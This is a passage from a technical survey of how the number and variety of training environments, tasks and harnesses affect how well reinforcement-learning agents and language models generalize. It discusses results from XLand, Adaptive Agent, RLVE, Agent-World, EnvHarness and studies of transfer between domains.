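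Most random tasks in a space this large are too easy or too hard to learn from. The training system therefore ran ten episodes of each candidate task with the agent and ten with a policy that acted at random. It kept a task only if the agent rarely scored high but reliably beat the random policy, and the random policy did badly. This resembles *DAPO*'s rule of keeping only tasks with mixed results. When the researchers removed only this filter, the agent's score at the tenth percentile of test tasks fell by about 65%.

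The agents trained in five generations, and the best agent from each became a teacher and an opponent for the next. Each agent ran on eight of Google's TPU chips and took about 50,000 steps per second. At that speed, each 20-billion-step run that tested parts of the method would take four to five days. One of the trained agents had played 700,000 different games.

The final agent earned some reward on every test task that a human could solve. This is a weak test, since one rewarded step out of 900 is enough. The 42 hand-made tasks that the researchers kept out of training are a better measure. The generator would rarely or never produce many of them. With no further training, the agent met its goal on these tasks for an average of 585 steps out of 900, which is at least 65% of the best possible score.

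The agent could play capture the flag, hide and seek, and king of the hill. When the task was to keep a sphere from reaching the bottom of a slope, it often pinned the sphere against a wall with its body. In one world the target was on an upper floor with no ramp, a situation that never occurred in training. The agent threw objects around until a slab landed against the ledge, then froze the slab in place with a gadget and walked up. Stooke and colleagues acknowledge that the throwing may just be a habit of moving things around when nothing else works. That would still be a useful general habit, but much less sophisticated than planning to build a ramp.

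The agent did less well at a version of rock-paper-scissors with coloured spheres. Its opponent always went for the yellow sphere, which purple beats. The agent scored by stealing the yellow sphere and keeping it, and never deliberately went for purple.

### Adaptive Agent, 2023

In XLand, the physics stayed the same from task to task, and the agent had one attempt at each. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, January 2023) changed both for DeepMind's Adaptive Agent. It added rules about how objects react. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might disappear and a purple cube appear. The generator can hide these rules, so the agent has to find them by experiment. The agent gets several trials at each task and keeps its memory when the world resets between them. This is the same meta-learning set-up as the button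 box, with object reactions in place of buttons.

The single-player agent had 353 million parameters and trained for 100 billion steps on tasks from a pool of 25 billion. A trial lasts at least 75 steps, so the agent could have played at most about 5% of the pool. The system kept an archive of the tasks on which it estimated the agent fell furthest short of what it could achieve, and trained the agent on those. This worked much better than picking tasks at random.

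The agent improved with extra trials on more than 80% of 1,000 new tasks from the same generator. On 30 hand-made tasks, it improved about as fast as human players. The absolute scores are harder to compare because the humans reported lag. In one task, combining the wrong pair of objects leads to a dead end. The agent tried different combinations in the early trials, and once it found the right one, it repeated that combination more efficiently.

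The agent failed a few tasks that humans could solve. One of them, Spacer Tool, requires using one object to move another, which is extremely rare in XLand. In early tests, human demonstrations helped on some tasks but could not make up for what was missing from the training distribution. So the agent could discover new rules of a familiar type, but had trouble with a kind of action it had hardly ever needed.

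Bauer and colleagues also tested the size of the task pool directly by comparing the pool of 25 billion tasks with one of 200 million. Agents trained on the larger pool did better on new tasks, especially the ones they found hardest. The pools differed less in variety than the 125-fold difference in task count suggests. The small pool combined 4,000 worlds with 50,000 games, and the large one combined 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games, so the large pool had only about ten times as many of each.

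The larger of two models gained more from the extra tasks. The same pattern appeared in CoinRun, where going from 100 to 4,000 levels added 29 points for the deeper network and 12 for the three-layer one. If this holds for language models, variety should become more valuable as models improve. That would benefit a laboratory that can afford both better models and more varied environments, but a better model would not reduce the demand for environments.

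The kind of task mattered as well as the number. When the researchers compared two task pools of equal size, one simpler than the other, they found that simple tasks could limit the benefit of a larger model.

### New levels from the same generator

All these agents transferred to new samples from the generator used in training, or to hand-made tasks built from the same parts. A new CoinRun level is a new task rather than a new environment, in the sense used earlier for code repositories, because the rules of the game don't change. Most of XLand's variety is also in its tasks, since Stooke and colleagues deliberately kept the controls, the type of observation and the physics constant. Adaptive Agent's hidden reactions come closest to new environments because they change what an action does, but they all follow the same template.

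The researchers trained a separate agent on each of Procgen's 16 games, so their results don't show whether practice in one game helps in another. Maze and Heist, for example, use the same algorithm to lay out their corridors. An agent trained on 10,000 mazes might have a head start in Heist, where it must also collect keys and open locks, but the researchers didn't test this.

There is some evidence that the choice of level generator matters. Cobbe and colleagues cite 2018 work by Justesen and others, who found that an agent's success on human-designed levels depended strongly on which generators had made its training levels. The choice of generator may matter for simulated offices too.

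### The missing scaling law

Soon after the XLand results, three researchers proposed measuring how the cost of generalization grows with the complexity of the problem. Their plan was to use one training algorithm on generated worlds, vary the number of states, games, actions and co-players, and record how much compute an agent needs to reach a fixed level of performance on new tasks. A simple count shows why the cost might explode. An agent that stores one action for every combination of state and game has

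$$|A|^{|S|\,|G|}$$

possible policies, where $|A|$, $|S|$ and $|G|$ are the numbers of actions, states and games. With four actions, ten states and five games there are $4^{50}$, or about $10^{30}$, and a sixth game multiplies that by about a million. The proposers expected this to be a severe overestimate, because a network can treat similar states and games alike. CoinRun supports them, since a few thousand levels were enough to play well on a set of over four billion.

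One participant in the discussion of the proposal pointed out that scaling laws existed for compute, model size and noise in the data, but none related the diversity of data to the generalization it produces. He wanted to know, for example, how many more examples of each problem a laboratory would need to get the same result if it halved the number of different problems. He suggested generating short random programs, training models on the output of few or many of them, and then measuring how well the models learned real text or code. A major obstacle was that nobody had a good measure of diversity for real data. Two years later, Raventós and colleagues' regression experiments avoided this obstacle by drawing every task from the same formula.

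Such experiments now take less compute. DeepMind didn't release XLand, but in 2023 other researchers released XLand-MiniGrid, a much faster version of the idea on a flat grid. They say it can run a trillion training steps in under 40 hours on eight GPUs.

The larger change is in what the agent has learned before reinforcement learning begins. CoinRun's agents started from random weights and had to learn from pixels what an obstacle looks like, so some of the thousands of levels went towards learning to recognise objects. A language model has already been trained on text about software, accounts and shops before its first rollout, and may need far fewer environments to learn how to act, as Kirsch and colleagues' image experiments suggest. Earlier training also mattered for DeepMind's Adaptive Agent. A large version did worse than a small one when both started from scratch, but clearly better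 when it first learned from a small trained agent.

Prior knowledge also makes language models' results harder to interpret. A CoinRun agent can't have seen a test level before its test, but a language model may have read the manual for a held-out program, or a solution to a held-out task, during its initial training. If its score on that program or task rises after reinforcement learning in other environments, the reinforcement learning may have taught it something new or made it better at using what it had already read. Both are useful, but the second would not help with work that nobody has written about.

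## Experiments that add environments to language-model training

The CoinRun researchers enlarged their training sets by adding levels of one game. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on language models but added new kinds of problems. They trained models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments and tested them on 50 others. Every run used the same training set-up, and no environment could run out of problems, so the experiment isolates the effect of the number of environments fairly well.

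The researchers wrote 400 environments by hand, drawing on programming contests, mathematics, classical algorithms and logic puzzles. Each has a text template, a program that generates problems and a program that scores answers. The tasks include sorting a list of numbers and completing a sudoku. The model has to work out the answer in text without running code, while the scoring program can run any code it needs.

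Many of these problems are easier to check than to solve. In the calculus environment, the generator builds a random function, differentiates it and gives the model only the derivative to integrate. The grader differentiates the model's answer and compares the result with that derivative, so neither the generator nor the grader has to compute an integral.

Under the rule-set definition used earlier, RLVE's 400 environments differ less from one another than the word "environment" suggests. In each, the model reads one problem and writes one answer, with no tools and no state that changes as it acts. The environments vary in the kind of reasoning they require and in how answers are graded. RLVE can therefore show whether training on varied problems improves reasoning on new ones, but not whether a model learns to explore unfamiliar software.

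### Difficulty that follows the model

Each generator takes a difficulty level $d$. In the sorting environment, the list has about $3\times 1.1^d$ numbers, which is 3 at level 0 and 20 at level 20. Training starts at level 0. The system draws levels evenly from a range $[\ell,h]$ and records how often the model succeeds at the top level. After at least 128 attempts there, it applies the rule

$$\text{if}\ \frac{\text{correct attempts}}{\text{all attempts}}\ge 0.9,\ \text{then}\quad h\leftarrow h+1,\quad \ell\leftarrow\max(0,\,h-3).$$

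The range covers at most four levels, and each environment has its own.

The model attempts each problem 16 times, and a group of 16 attempts produces no update if all succeed or all fail. The rule prevents this in most groups. If the model succeeds 90% of the time under a pass-or-fail grader, all 16 attempts succeed in about 19% of groups, so about four in five problems at the top level still produce an update just before the range moves up.

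Zeng and colleagues tested the adaptive-difficulty rule by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on sorting and on multiplication. With difficulty fixed at levels 0 and 1, the model soon solved everything and stopped learning. With levels from 0 to 100, it learned slowly; in sorting, half of those levels require lists of more than about 350 numbers. On new problems from the training environment, adaptive difficulty did about as well as a fixed range of 0 to 20 or better, even though the test problems came from that range. It also did better on the 50 held-out environments. Choosing better difficulty levels can therefore improve transfer even with a single training environment. A comparison that changes both difficulty and the variety of environments can't separate their effects.

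Setting the difficulty by hand gets harder as the number of environments grows. When the researchers trained on 256 environments together, the top difficulty level after 400 steps ranged from 0 to 12 across environments, so a model could still be failing the easiest problems in one environment after moving up 12 levels in another. A fixed difficulty range of 0 to 20 in every environment gave worse results for all four models they tried.

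### From one environment to 256

The smallest training set contained only multiplication. The set of 4 environments added division, sorting and a number game. The set of 16 also included problems such as finding shortest paths and satisfying logical formulas, and the set of 256 added 240 more. For the test, the researchers set aside 50 randomly chosen environments and generated 50 problems from each, at difficulty levels 0 to 4.

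The experiments used four models. One was the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which had been trained no further after its initial training on text. The other three had 1.5 billion parameters. R1-Distill had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, while DeepScaleR and ProRL had already gone through reinforcement learning. For all four models, each larger set of training environments raised accuracy on the held-out environments.

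More data can't explain this result, because even the multiplication environment can generate new problems indefinitely. Each training step uses 128 problems, so 400 steps use 51,200, whether they are all multiplications or are spread across 256 environments at an average of 200 each. The model trained on 256 environments still does better on new kinds of problems. Zeng and colleagues cite *Super-NaturalInstructions*, a 2022 collection of more than 1,600 language tasks, as evidence that adding tasks also mattered more than adding examples in supervised training, where a model learns to imitate worked answers.

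It is harder to judge whether the curve flattens. The researchers plot accuracy over the course of training but give no table of final scores, so the exact gain from each enlargement isn't available. Accuracy was still improving at 256 environments, but going from 4 to 16 adds only 12 environments, while going from 16 to 256 adds 240. For the average gain per added environment to stay the same, the last step would have to raise accuracy 20 times as much as the one before. Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, this could happen only if the earlier gain was below five points. Accuracy could therefore rise steadily across the four sizes plotted even if the gain per environment fell sharply.

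The experiment also used only one set of environments at each size, so it can't separate the effect of the number of environments from the effect of which ones were chosen. For example, multiplication may be unusually poor for learning general reasoning, and a model trained only on sudoku might have done better. Testing several different sets of each size would show how much the choice matters.

A more serious concern is that the larger sets contain closer relatives of the held-out environments. The set of 256 includes CountdownEqual, SkyscraperSumPuzzle, SingleStackSorting and MinimumWeightedSpanningTree, which resemble the held-out CountdownClose, SkyscraperPuzzle, DoubleStackSorting and MinimumSpanningTree. None of these relatives are in the set of 16. The improvement from 16 to 256 could therefore come from better general reasoning, from practice on the relatives, or from both. To separate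 these explanations, the researchers could remove the relatives from training or report how the gain on each held-out environment varies with its distance from the nearest training environment.

Even when no held-out environment closely resembles a training environment, the two sets have the same authors and follow the same conventions. Graders penalize answers they can't parse, so some of what transfers may be the ability to format lists, grids and formulas correctly. Tests written by other people are therefore a better check of broad transfer.

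### What RLVE added on outside benchmarks

Zeng and colleagues also trained on all 400 environments and tested on six benchmarks that none of the environments imitates. Four cover mathematics, including the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American school competition. The other two are LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems, and BBEH, a set of hard reasoning questions.

ProRL had already been trained with reinforcement learning for more than 20,000 GPU-hours on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science and logic, and its performance had levelled off. Training it for a further 1,100 GPU-hours on the 400 environments raised its average benchmark score by 3.37 points. Training it for 3,600 more GPU-hours on the original problems instead raised the score by only 0.49 points.

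So this small model could still learn more after it plateaued. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety, because the new environments also had adaptive difficulty, and a model that has stopped learning from one dataset might improve on almost any suitable new one. A run on only 16 of the RLVE environments would have shown how much the other 384 contributed, but the researchers report no outside-benchmark results for such a run.

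Their other comparison started from OpenThinker3, a model of the same size that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning for reasoning. Training on the 400 environments beat the same number of steps on DeepMath-103K, a set of about 103,000 difficult mathematics problems, by about two points on average. The advantage was consistent on programming, reasoning and most of the mathematics. Results were about equal on AIME, a mathematics competition, even though the environments consisted of puzzles and algorithms. This is good evidence of transfer between kinds of reasoning, though the gain was modest and the model very small.

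### One environment or four

Zhang and colleagues argue that adding tasks inside one environment optimizes performance in that environment, whereas a general agent must perform well on average across many. These goals can diverge when the environments reward different behaviour. A laboratory could test whether they do by training on a fixed number of problems drawn from either one environment or several.

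In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), some of them at Meta, used a large model, GPT-OSS 120B, to write programming problems for four environments. In induction, the model being trained gets a description and example inputs and outputs, and must write the program. In deduction, it gets a program and an input and must give the output. In abduction, it gets a program and an output and must find an input that produces that output. In fuzzing, it must find a valid input that makes a piece of code fail its test.

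The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on either 20,000 induction problems or 5,000 problems from each of the four environments. The mixed set led to significantly better results on two mathematics benchmarks. On LiveCodeBench, the model trained on the mixed set was slightly less likely to solve a problem in one attempt but more likely to solve it at least once in ten attempts. Training on induction alone made the model overfit to easy programming problems and get worse at medium ones, which didn't happen with the mixed set.

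Both sets had 20,000 problems, so the number of problems doesn't explain the difference. Elsewhere in the study, performance still levelled off early when the researchers increased the number of real contest problems from 25,000 to 81,000. Adding 20,000 synthetic induction problems to 25,000 real ones improved Qwen3-8B's programming but left its mathematics about the same or slightly worse. Its mathematics improved only when the training included different kinds of programming problem.

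However, deduction alone, rather than the variety of the four environments, might account for the gain in mathematics. Deduction involves predicting a program's output, which requires careful calculation and is closer to mathematics than writing a program is. A run on 20,000 deduction problems would have tested this, but the only single-environment run used induction. Sancaktar and colleagues suggest that different environments may help different skills, which would make part of the result an example of coverage.

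Problem difficulty could also explain the reduced overfitting. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on about 3,000 problems of a single difficulty. Training on medium problems gave overall results at least as good as training on easy ones, and better results on medium and hard test problems. The comparison of one environment with four used the same number of problems, but the paper doesn't describe matching their difficulty. If the other three environments supplied fewer easy problems, that alone could have reduced the overfitting.

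Sancaktar and colleagues also trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on the 20,000 problems from four environments and compared it with the same model trained on 25,000 real contest problems. The model trained on synthetic problems again did better on mathematics and on solving programming problems within ten attempts. This extends the result to another model family but is weaker evidence about the effect of variety, because the source of the problems changed along with the number of environments.

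### Hundreds and thousands of simulated tools

The environments in these two studies consist of self-contained problems. Other projects generate environments in which the model calls tools and changes a simulated state over many steps, which is closer to the office work that labs want to automate. *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling* (Fang, Cai and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, takes this approach and links the range of tools a model can use competently to the diversity of its training environments.

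*Agent-World* (2026) covers a much wider range of environment counts than RLVE, with models trained on 0, 10, 100, 500, 1,000 and 1,978 environments. The models were tested on four kinds of tasks outside the training environments, including database work, web search and airline customer service. The average score rose from 18.4% with no environments to 38.5% with all of them. Scores rose sharply between 10 and 100 environments and again between 100 and 500, then kept rising by smaller amounts.

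The gains differed widely between the four tasks. The web-search score rose from 7% to 47%, which alone raised the average score by 10 points, half of the total gain. The database score rose from 4.8% to 19.9%. A model that scores 7% on web search may be failing for a simple reason, such as calling the search tool incorrectly, and a few hundred environments may be enough to fix that. If so, much of the early rise could come from learning to use tools at all, leaving less to gain from later environments.

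The flattening after 500 environments may occur because later environments resemble earlier ones, because the model is too small to make use of more variety, or because its test scores are already close to the highest it can achieve. The early rise may come from the number of tasks rather than the number of environments, since larger collections usually contain more tasks as well. Holding the total number of tasks and training steps fixed, as in Sancaktar and colleagues' comparison, would separate the effect of more environments from that of more tasks.

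*EnvFactory* (2026) reports diminishing returns over a much smaller range. Its experiments used 50, 75 and 85 environments and three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Scores on a test of multi-step tool use rose with each increase, but rose more from 50 to 75 environments than from 75 to 85. However, the first step added 25 environments and the second added 10, so the first gain would be two and a half times the second if every environment contributed equally. The smaller second gain is therefore not by itself evidence of a plateau.

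The full *EnvFactory* collection of 85 environments and 2,575 tasks also gave better results than several larger collections. The number of environments is therefore a poor way to compare projects, because environments also differ in quality. A model can learn less from a large collection with faulty graders than from a small one that works.

The models in *EnvFactory* went through supervised training before reinforcement learning, and both stages used the larger sets of environments, so the curve can't show which stage benefited. Supervised training alone can raise scores. In *EnvScaler* (2026), supervised training in synthetic environments raised the average score of three models by 8.67 points on a similar test, before any reinforcement learning. *EnvScaler* varied the number of environments in the supervised stage, so those results show how much a model gains from imitating successful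 work in more settings, which may differ from what it gains by trial and error.

Reinforcement learning improved the models further in *EnvScaler*, but smaller models benefited less. The paper attributes this to their weaker starting abilities, which make them more sensitive to reward errors and lead them to learn strategies that transfer poorly to new environments. Larger networks also gained more from additional training worlds in CoinRun and Adaptive Agent. Most language-model experiments use models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, so they may understate how much variety would help a frontier model. They may also overstate it, because a stronger model starts with many of the skills that a small one is still learning.

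### Choosing harnesses carefully

The number of harnesses is easier to study than the number of environments because the tasks can stay the same. Besides the runs with 1 and 18 harnesses described earlier, Bai and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 3 harnesses, a random set of 18, and all 243. The runs had equal training budgets.

The three harnesses together contained every version of all five components. In the chosen set of 18 harnesses, every pair of versions from two different components appeared exactly twice. The table gives scores on two benchmarks, first in unseen combinations of the same components and then in Claude Code.

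| Training harnesses | ClawGym-Bench, unseen combinations | ClawGym-Bench, Claude Code | PinchBench, unseen combinations | PinchBench, Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.3 | 39.0 | 45.6 | 41.0 |
| 3, covering every component version | 48.8 | 43.8 | 49.0 | 48.8 |
| 18, chosen at random | 47.9 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 48.7 |
| 18, covering every pair of versions | 52.8 | 45.4 | 56.2 | 51.5 |

Training on three well-chosen harnesses worked about as well as training on 18 random ones, and training on the chosen set of 18 worked better than either. Training on all 243 worked less well than training on the chosen 18, even though the 243 included the combinations used in the test.

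The fixed budget helps explain this. Each run had 300 steps with 16 tasks per step, or 4,800 groups of attempts. That is about 267 groups per harness with 18 harnesses, but only about 20 with 243. The other 225 harnesses also add only larger combinations of parts that the model has already seen in pairs. In RLVE, each added environment brought a new kind of problem, and the largest set did best. Together, the two studies suggest that adding variety helps when it brings new parts, but that when it only recombines old ones, the loss of practice on each combination soon outweighs the benefit.

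The benefit also depends on which single harness is used as the baseline. The main comparison uses a plain harness with clear tool names, complete records of earlier steps and no required procedure. After training in that harness alone, the model averaged 28.6% in Claude Code across three benchmarks, compared with 37.2% after training in the 18 selected harnesses. But Bai and colleagues also trained the model in each of three other harnesses alone. One of these had renamed tools, extra useless tools, shortened records of earlier steps and a requirement to plan and check progress. After training in it alone, the model averaged 36.1% in Claude Code.

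Nearly all the advantage of variety disappears in Claude Code when the single harness is demanding enough. More of it remains in the unseen combinations, where the chosen 18 averaged 40.9% and the best single harness 35.8%. For transfer to real software, one difficult setting may give much of the benefit of many varied ones. RLVE's smallest set, which contains only multiplication, could also be too easy to serve as a strong baseline.

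The gain from variety also depends on the training algorithm. With GRPO, 18 harnesses raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average in unseen combinations by 9.8 points over the plain harness. With PPO, the older method that GRPO modifies, the gain was 3.6 points. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the gains were 5.2 points with GRPO and 4.9 with PPO. The larger model did not clearly benefit more from variety.

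Some of the task-related confounds are weaker in this study. The same group created the 13,500 training tasks and ClawGym-Bench, but PinchBench and the third benchmark, a set of professional tasks called JobBench-Easy, come from other teams. Training in 18 harnesses produced higher scores than training in the plain one on all three benchmarks. It also lowered performance in the familiar setting only slightly. On ClawGym-Bench, the larger model scored 59.6% in the plain harness after training in 18, and 59.8% after training in the plain harness alone. The searcher in the button-box example gave up much more for its flexibility.

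Training on each task in two different harnesses also helped, but using four removed the benefit. In the main runs, each task appeared in two similar harnesses in consecutive steps, and the model scored 52.8% on ClawGym-Bench's unseen combinations. The score fell to 49.8% when the researchers repeated each task in the same harness, and to 49.6% when they used four harnesses per task. Changing the harness while keeping the task the same may make it easier for training to reinforce what the solution requires.

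### Environments aimed at a model's weaknesses

RLVE adjusts difficulty along a scale that its designers built into each environment. *EnvHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tries to identify the skills a model is weak at, then alters existing environments to make the model practise them. An EnvHarness wraps the environment and leaves the model's own software unchanged. It can change how an episode starts, what the model may do and what it sees, but the original grader still scores the result.

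One example comes from ALFWorld, a household simulator in which the model acts through text. The task is to put a clean mug on a desk, and the mug is normally in plain view. One modified version puts the mug in a closed drawer, so the model has to search for it. Another cuts the room description to two sentences. A third adds a second task after the mug is in place, which tests whether the model can pursue a longer goal.

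A system called EnvRigger makes most of these changes automatically. It runs the model on a task, examines the successes and failures, and modifies the environment to target a weakness, such as repeating a useless action. It then reruns the model in the modified environment and rejects or revises the change if the task has become impossible or is still too easy.

In most of the experiments, the system extracts short written skills from the attempts, such as advice to run the relevant tests before and after changing code, and supplies them to the model on new tasks without updating its weights. On SWE-bench Verified, the model solved 47.7% of problems without skills and 54.8% with skills from 300 modified environments. It solved 52.1% with skills from 300 original environments and 50.4% with skills from 300 artificially generated ones. At 300 environments, the scores from original and generated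 environments had flattened, while the score from modified ones was still rising.

This supports aiming environments at a model's weaknesses, but only when the environments are used to produce written advice. The 300 environments produced just 15 skills, which the model reads as advice, whereas reinforcement learning changes the model's weights. The comparison also counts environments rather than attempts, although EnvRigger needs extra attempts to diagnose the model and check each modification. The differences are not large compared with the variation between runs. In the paper's main test on the same benchmark, modified environments led to a score of 52.6% and original ones to 49.9%, with standard deviations of about 2.7 points.

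In a smaller experiment that did update weights, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO in either original or modified versions of ALFWorld and WebShop, a simulated online shop. In WebShop, training in the modified environments raised the average score from 75.6 to 79.2 and the success rate from 66.0% to 67.4%. In ALFWorld, it raised success on familiar types of task from 81.4% to 87.9%. On types absent from training, success was slightly lower with the modified environments, at 88.8% compared with 89.6% with the originals.

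The written skills had shown the opposite pattern in ALFWorld. With a different model and no weight updates, skills from modified environments beat those from original ones by 9.0 points on unfamiliar types of task but by only 2.9 on familiar ones. The reinforcement-learning test may have left too little room for a similar gain, because the model trained in the original environments already did better on unfamiliar types than on familiar ones. Testing whether training a model's weights on its weaknesses also improves transfer would require harder tasks, on which the model trained in the original environments does worse on unfamiliar types than on familiar ones.

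## How far the gains travel from the training domain

A more direct way to study transfer is to train a model in one environment and test it in others that are increasingly different. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo et al., 2026) did this with five environments. WebShop, a simulated shop, and ALFWorld, a simulated household, also appeared in the EnvHarness experiments. In SearchQA the model answers questions with the help of a search engine, in TextCraft it crafts Minecraft items, and in BabyAI it follows instructions in a grid world. The researchers trained versions of Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters, using GRPO with eight attempts per task.

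### Harder tasks and unfamiliar environments

The shortest transfer is from easy to hard tasks within one environment. Xi and colleagues divided each environment's tasks into easy and hard ones by how well a 7-billion-parameter model did on them before training. Training that model only on easy WebShop tasks raised its score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5, close to the 81.4 it reached by training on the hard tasks. In SearchQA, training on easy questions raised the score on hard ones only from 10.4 to 21.1. Every WebShop order uses the same search box and product pages, so much of what a model learns on easy orders applies to hard ones. Hard SearchQA questions probably have less in common with easy ones.

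The researchers also recommend training on easy tasks before hard ones. This order gave the best overall score in five of the ten combinations of model and environment, so the evidence is mixed.

The gains shrink sharply when the environment changes. The first row of the table gives the untrained 7-billion-parameter model's scores, and the other rows give the change in points after training in a single environment.

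| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Average elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained score | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 | |
| WebShop | +57.9 | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | +14.9 | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | +47.3 | +4.9 | +11.0 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | +65.4 | +5.9 | +3.1 |
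| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | +21.8 | −3.2 |

On average, training in one environment added 41 points there and 3.4 points in the others. For the smaller model, the averages were 51 and 3.3. Fifteen of the 20 transfers in the table are positive, but each test set has only 90 to 400 tasks, so changes of a point or two may be noise.

Some environments are much easier to transfer to than others. BabyAI scores rose by 10.6 points on average after training on other environments, while ALFWorld scores fell by 1.4. ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens" for every invalid command, so a model that hasn't learned the commands gets little feedback to learn them from.

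Xi and colleagues looked at individual attempts to explain the largest effects. The untrained model tends to paste the whole shopping request into WebShop's search box. After training in SearchQA, it searches for the important details and picks them out of the results, a skill both environments require. BabyAI lists the available actions at each step. The researchers think the model came to depend on this list and then failed in WebShop, which doesn't provide one. However, the smaller model's WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4 after the same BabyAI training, so dependence on the list can't be the whole explanation.

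The researchers then trained the larger model in a second environment after the first, for all 20 ordered pairs. Its score in the first environment fell by only two points on average, and the largest loss was nine points, in TextCraft after training in SearchQA. But only five of the 20 pairs produced a higher score in the second environment than training there alone. When trained in ALFWorld and then BabyAI, the model scored 75.6 in BabyAI, compared with 88.8 after training only in BabyAI.

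In the three environments that each pair left out of training, scores averaged 3.8 points above the untrained model's, compared with 3.4 after training in a single environment. The second environment and the extra training it involved therefore added almost no transfer. Two environments are too few to rule out a benefit from hundreds. Training order also mattered. The model scored 40.6 in TextCraft after BabyAI followed by SearchQA, but only 25.0 after the reverse order, which is below its untrained score.

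Training on a mixture of all five environments gave about the same final scores as training on them one after another. No environment was held out, so this result shows coverage of the training environments and doesn't test transfer to new ones.

### Losing skills the model already had

Xi and colleagues found small gains, but Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) found losses in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B in one of four environments (WebShop, ALFWorld, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and the simulated laboratory SciWorld) and tested it in the other three. In the runs that covered all four environments, performance fell in all 12 transfers, by between 2 and 8 points.

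The starting points probably explain much of the disagreement. The untrained Llama model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so before these runs Liu and colleagues trained it on expert demonstrations from SciWorld and recorded attempts from WebShop and ALFWorld. A model prepared this way can already operate those environments, so it has less to gain from training in other environments and more to forget. Yet the Sokoban score also fell, from 14.1 to between 9.0 and 12.0, although Sokoban was not part of the preparation. In a second set of runs without the demonstrations, Sokoban scores rose very slightly after training in other environments.

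Realism was a poor guide to which training environment did the least harm. ALFWorld and SciWorld both involve moving and manipulating objects, yet the model scored 10.0 in SciWorld after training in ALFWorld and 13.0 after training in Sokoban, an abstract puzzle. Liu and colleagues suggest that environments preserve other skills better when they show the model more text at each step and require longer plans. Four environments are too few to establish this by correlation, so they tested the effect of more text directly by adding irrelevant sentences, such as a remark about the colour of a wall, to what the model saw in half of its training attempts. For the model trained in WebShop, this raised the ALFWorld score from 17.0 to 25.8, higher than before the WebShop training. The added text improved average scores outside the training environment in all six comparisons, though they often stayed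 below their levels before training. This fits the argument that variety makes shortcuts fail, and adding sentences takes far less work than building another environment.

### Mathematics, science, logic and puzzles

Mathematics is a popular training domain because a program can check the answers. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone, once with reinforcement learning (GRPO) and once by imitating a larger model's correct solutions. Reinforcement learning raised the average on four mathematics benchmarks from 27.7 to 53.8. The average also rose by 21 points on four other reasoning benchmarks, and by 7.5 points on four tests of skills such as instruction following and conversational question answering. Imitation produced almost as large a gain in mathematics, but cut the average on those last four tests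 from 45.7 to 21.1.

The average gain of 21 points makes the transfer look broader than it was, because about two thirds of the total came from one planning benchmark, where the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. Scores on the other three benchmarks, which cover science, programming and medicine, rose by an average of 9.5 points. Huan and colleagues also compared more than 20 published models and found that those trained by reinforcement learning transferred their gains to other domains better than those trained by imitation. The published models differ in many other ways, but the controlled experiment had a similar result.

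In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 problems from one of four domains. The table shows the change in accuracy, in points, on a test from each domain.

| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
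| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on logic problems improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did. Performance on logic and puzzles improved little unless the model trained on that same domain. Yang and colleagues suspect that the model had seen a lot of mathematics in its initial training on text but little of the other two, so any kind of reinforcement learning could bring out its mathematical ability.

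However, some of these gains are probably not gains in reasoning. Guessing would give 25% on the science test, GPQA, which has four options per question, but the untrained model scored only about 10%. It must often have failed to give an answer that the grader could read. After training on mathematics it scored 19.6%, still below guessing. There is a similar problem with the mathematics test, MATH500, a standard set of 500 problems. Yang and colleagues' runs started at about 40%, while Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured the same untrained model at 71.6% in *Where and What to Reward?*. This difference is larger than any of the mathematics gains in the table, and it presumably comes from how each group prompted the model and read its answers.

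*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports the same effect. An untrained model scored 13% on MATH500, largely because it didn't put its answers in the expected form. Imitation training on a different mathematical task raised the score to 55%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 65%. The 10-point gain from reinforcement learning is better evidence of transfer than the 42-point gain from imitation training, much of which may come from learning the answer format.

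Some transfer remains when formatting is a minor factor. Yin and colleagues checked the untrained model's errors on MATH500 and found correct reasoning with a badly formatted answer in only 1.8% of cases. Training on mathematics raised the score by 8.2 points, and training on a mixture of other, mostly scientific subjects raised it by 6.0. Training on mathematics also raised the score on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, from 58.5 to 82.9, although the training problems contained almost no programming. Training on neighbouring domains therefore does improve mathematics, but by much less than Yang and colleagues' table suggests.

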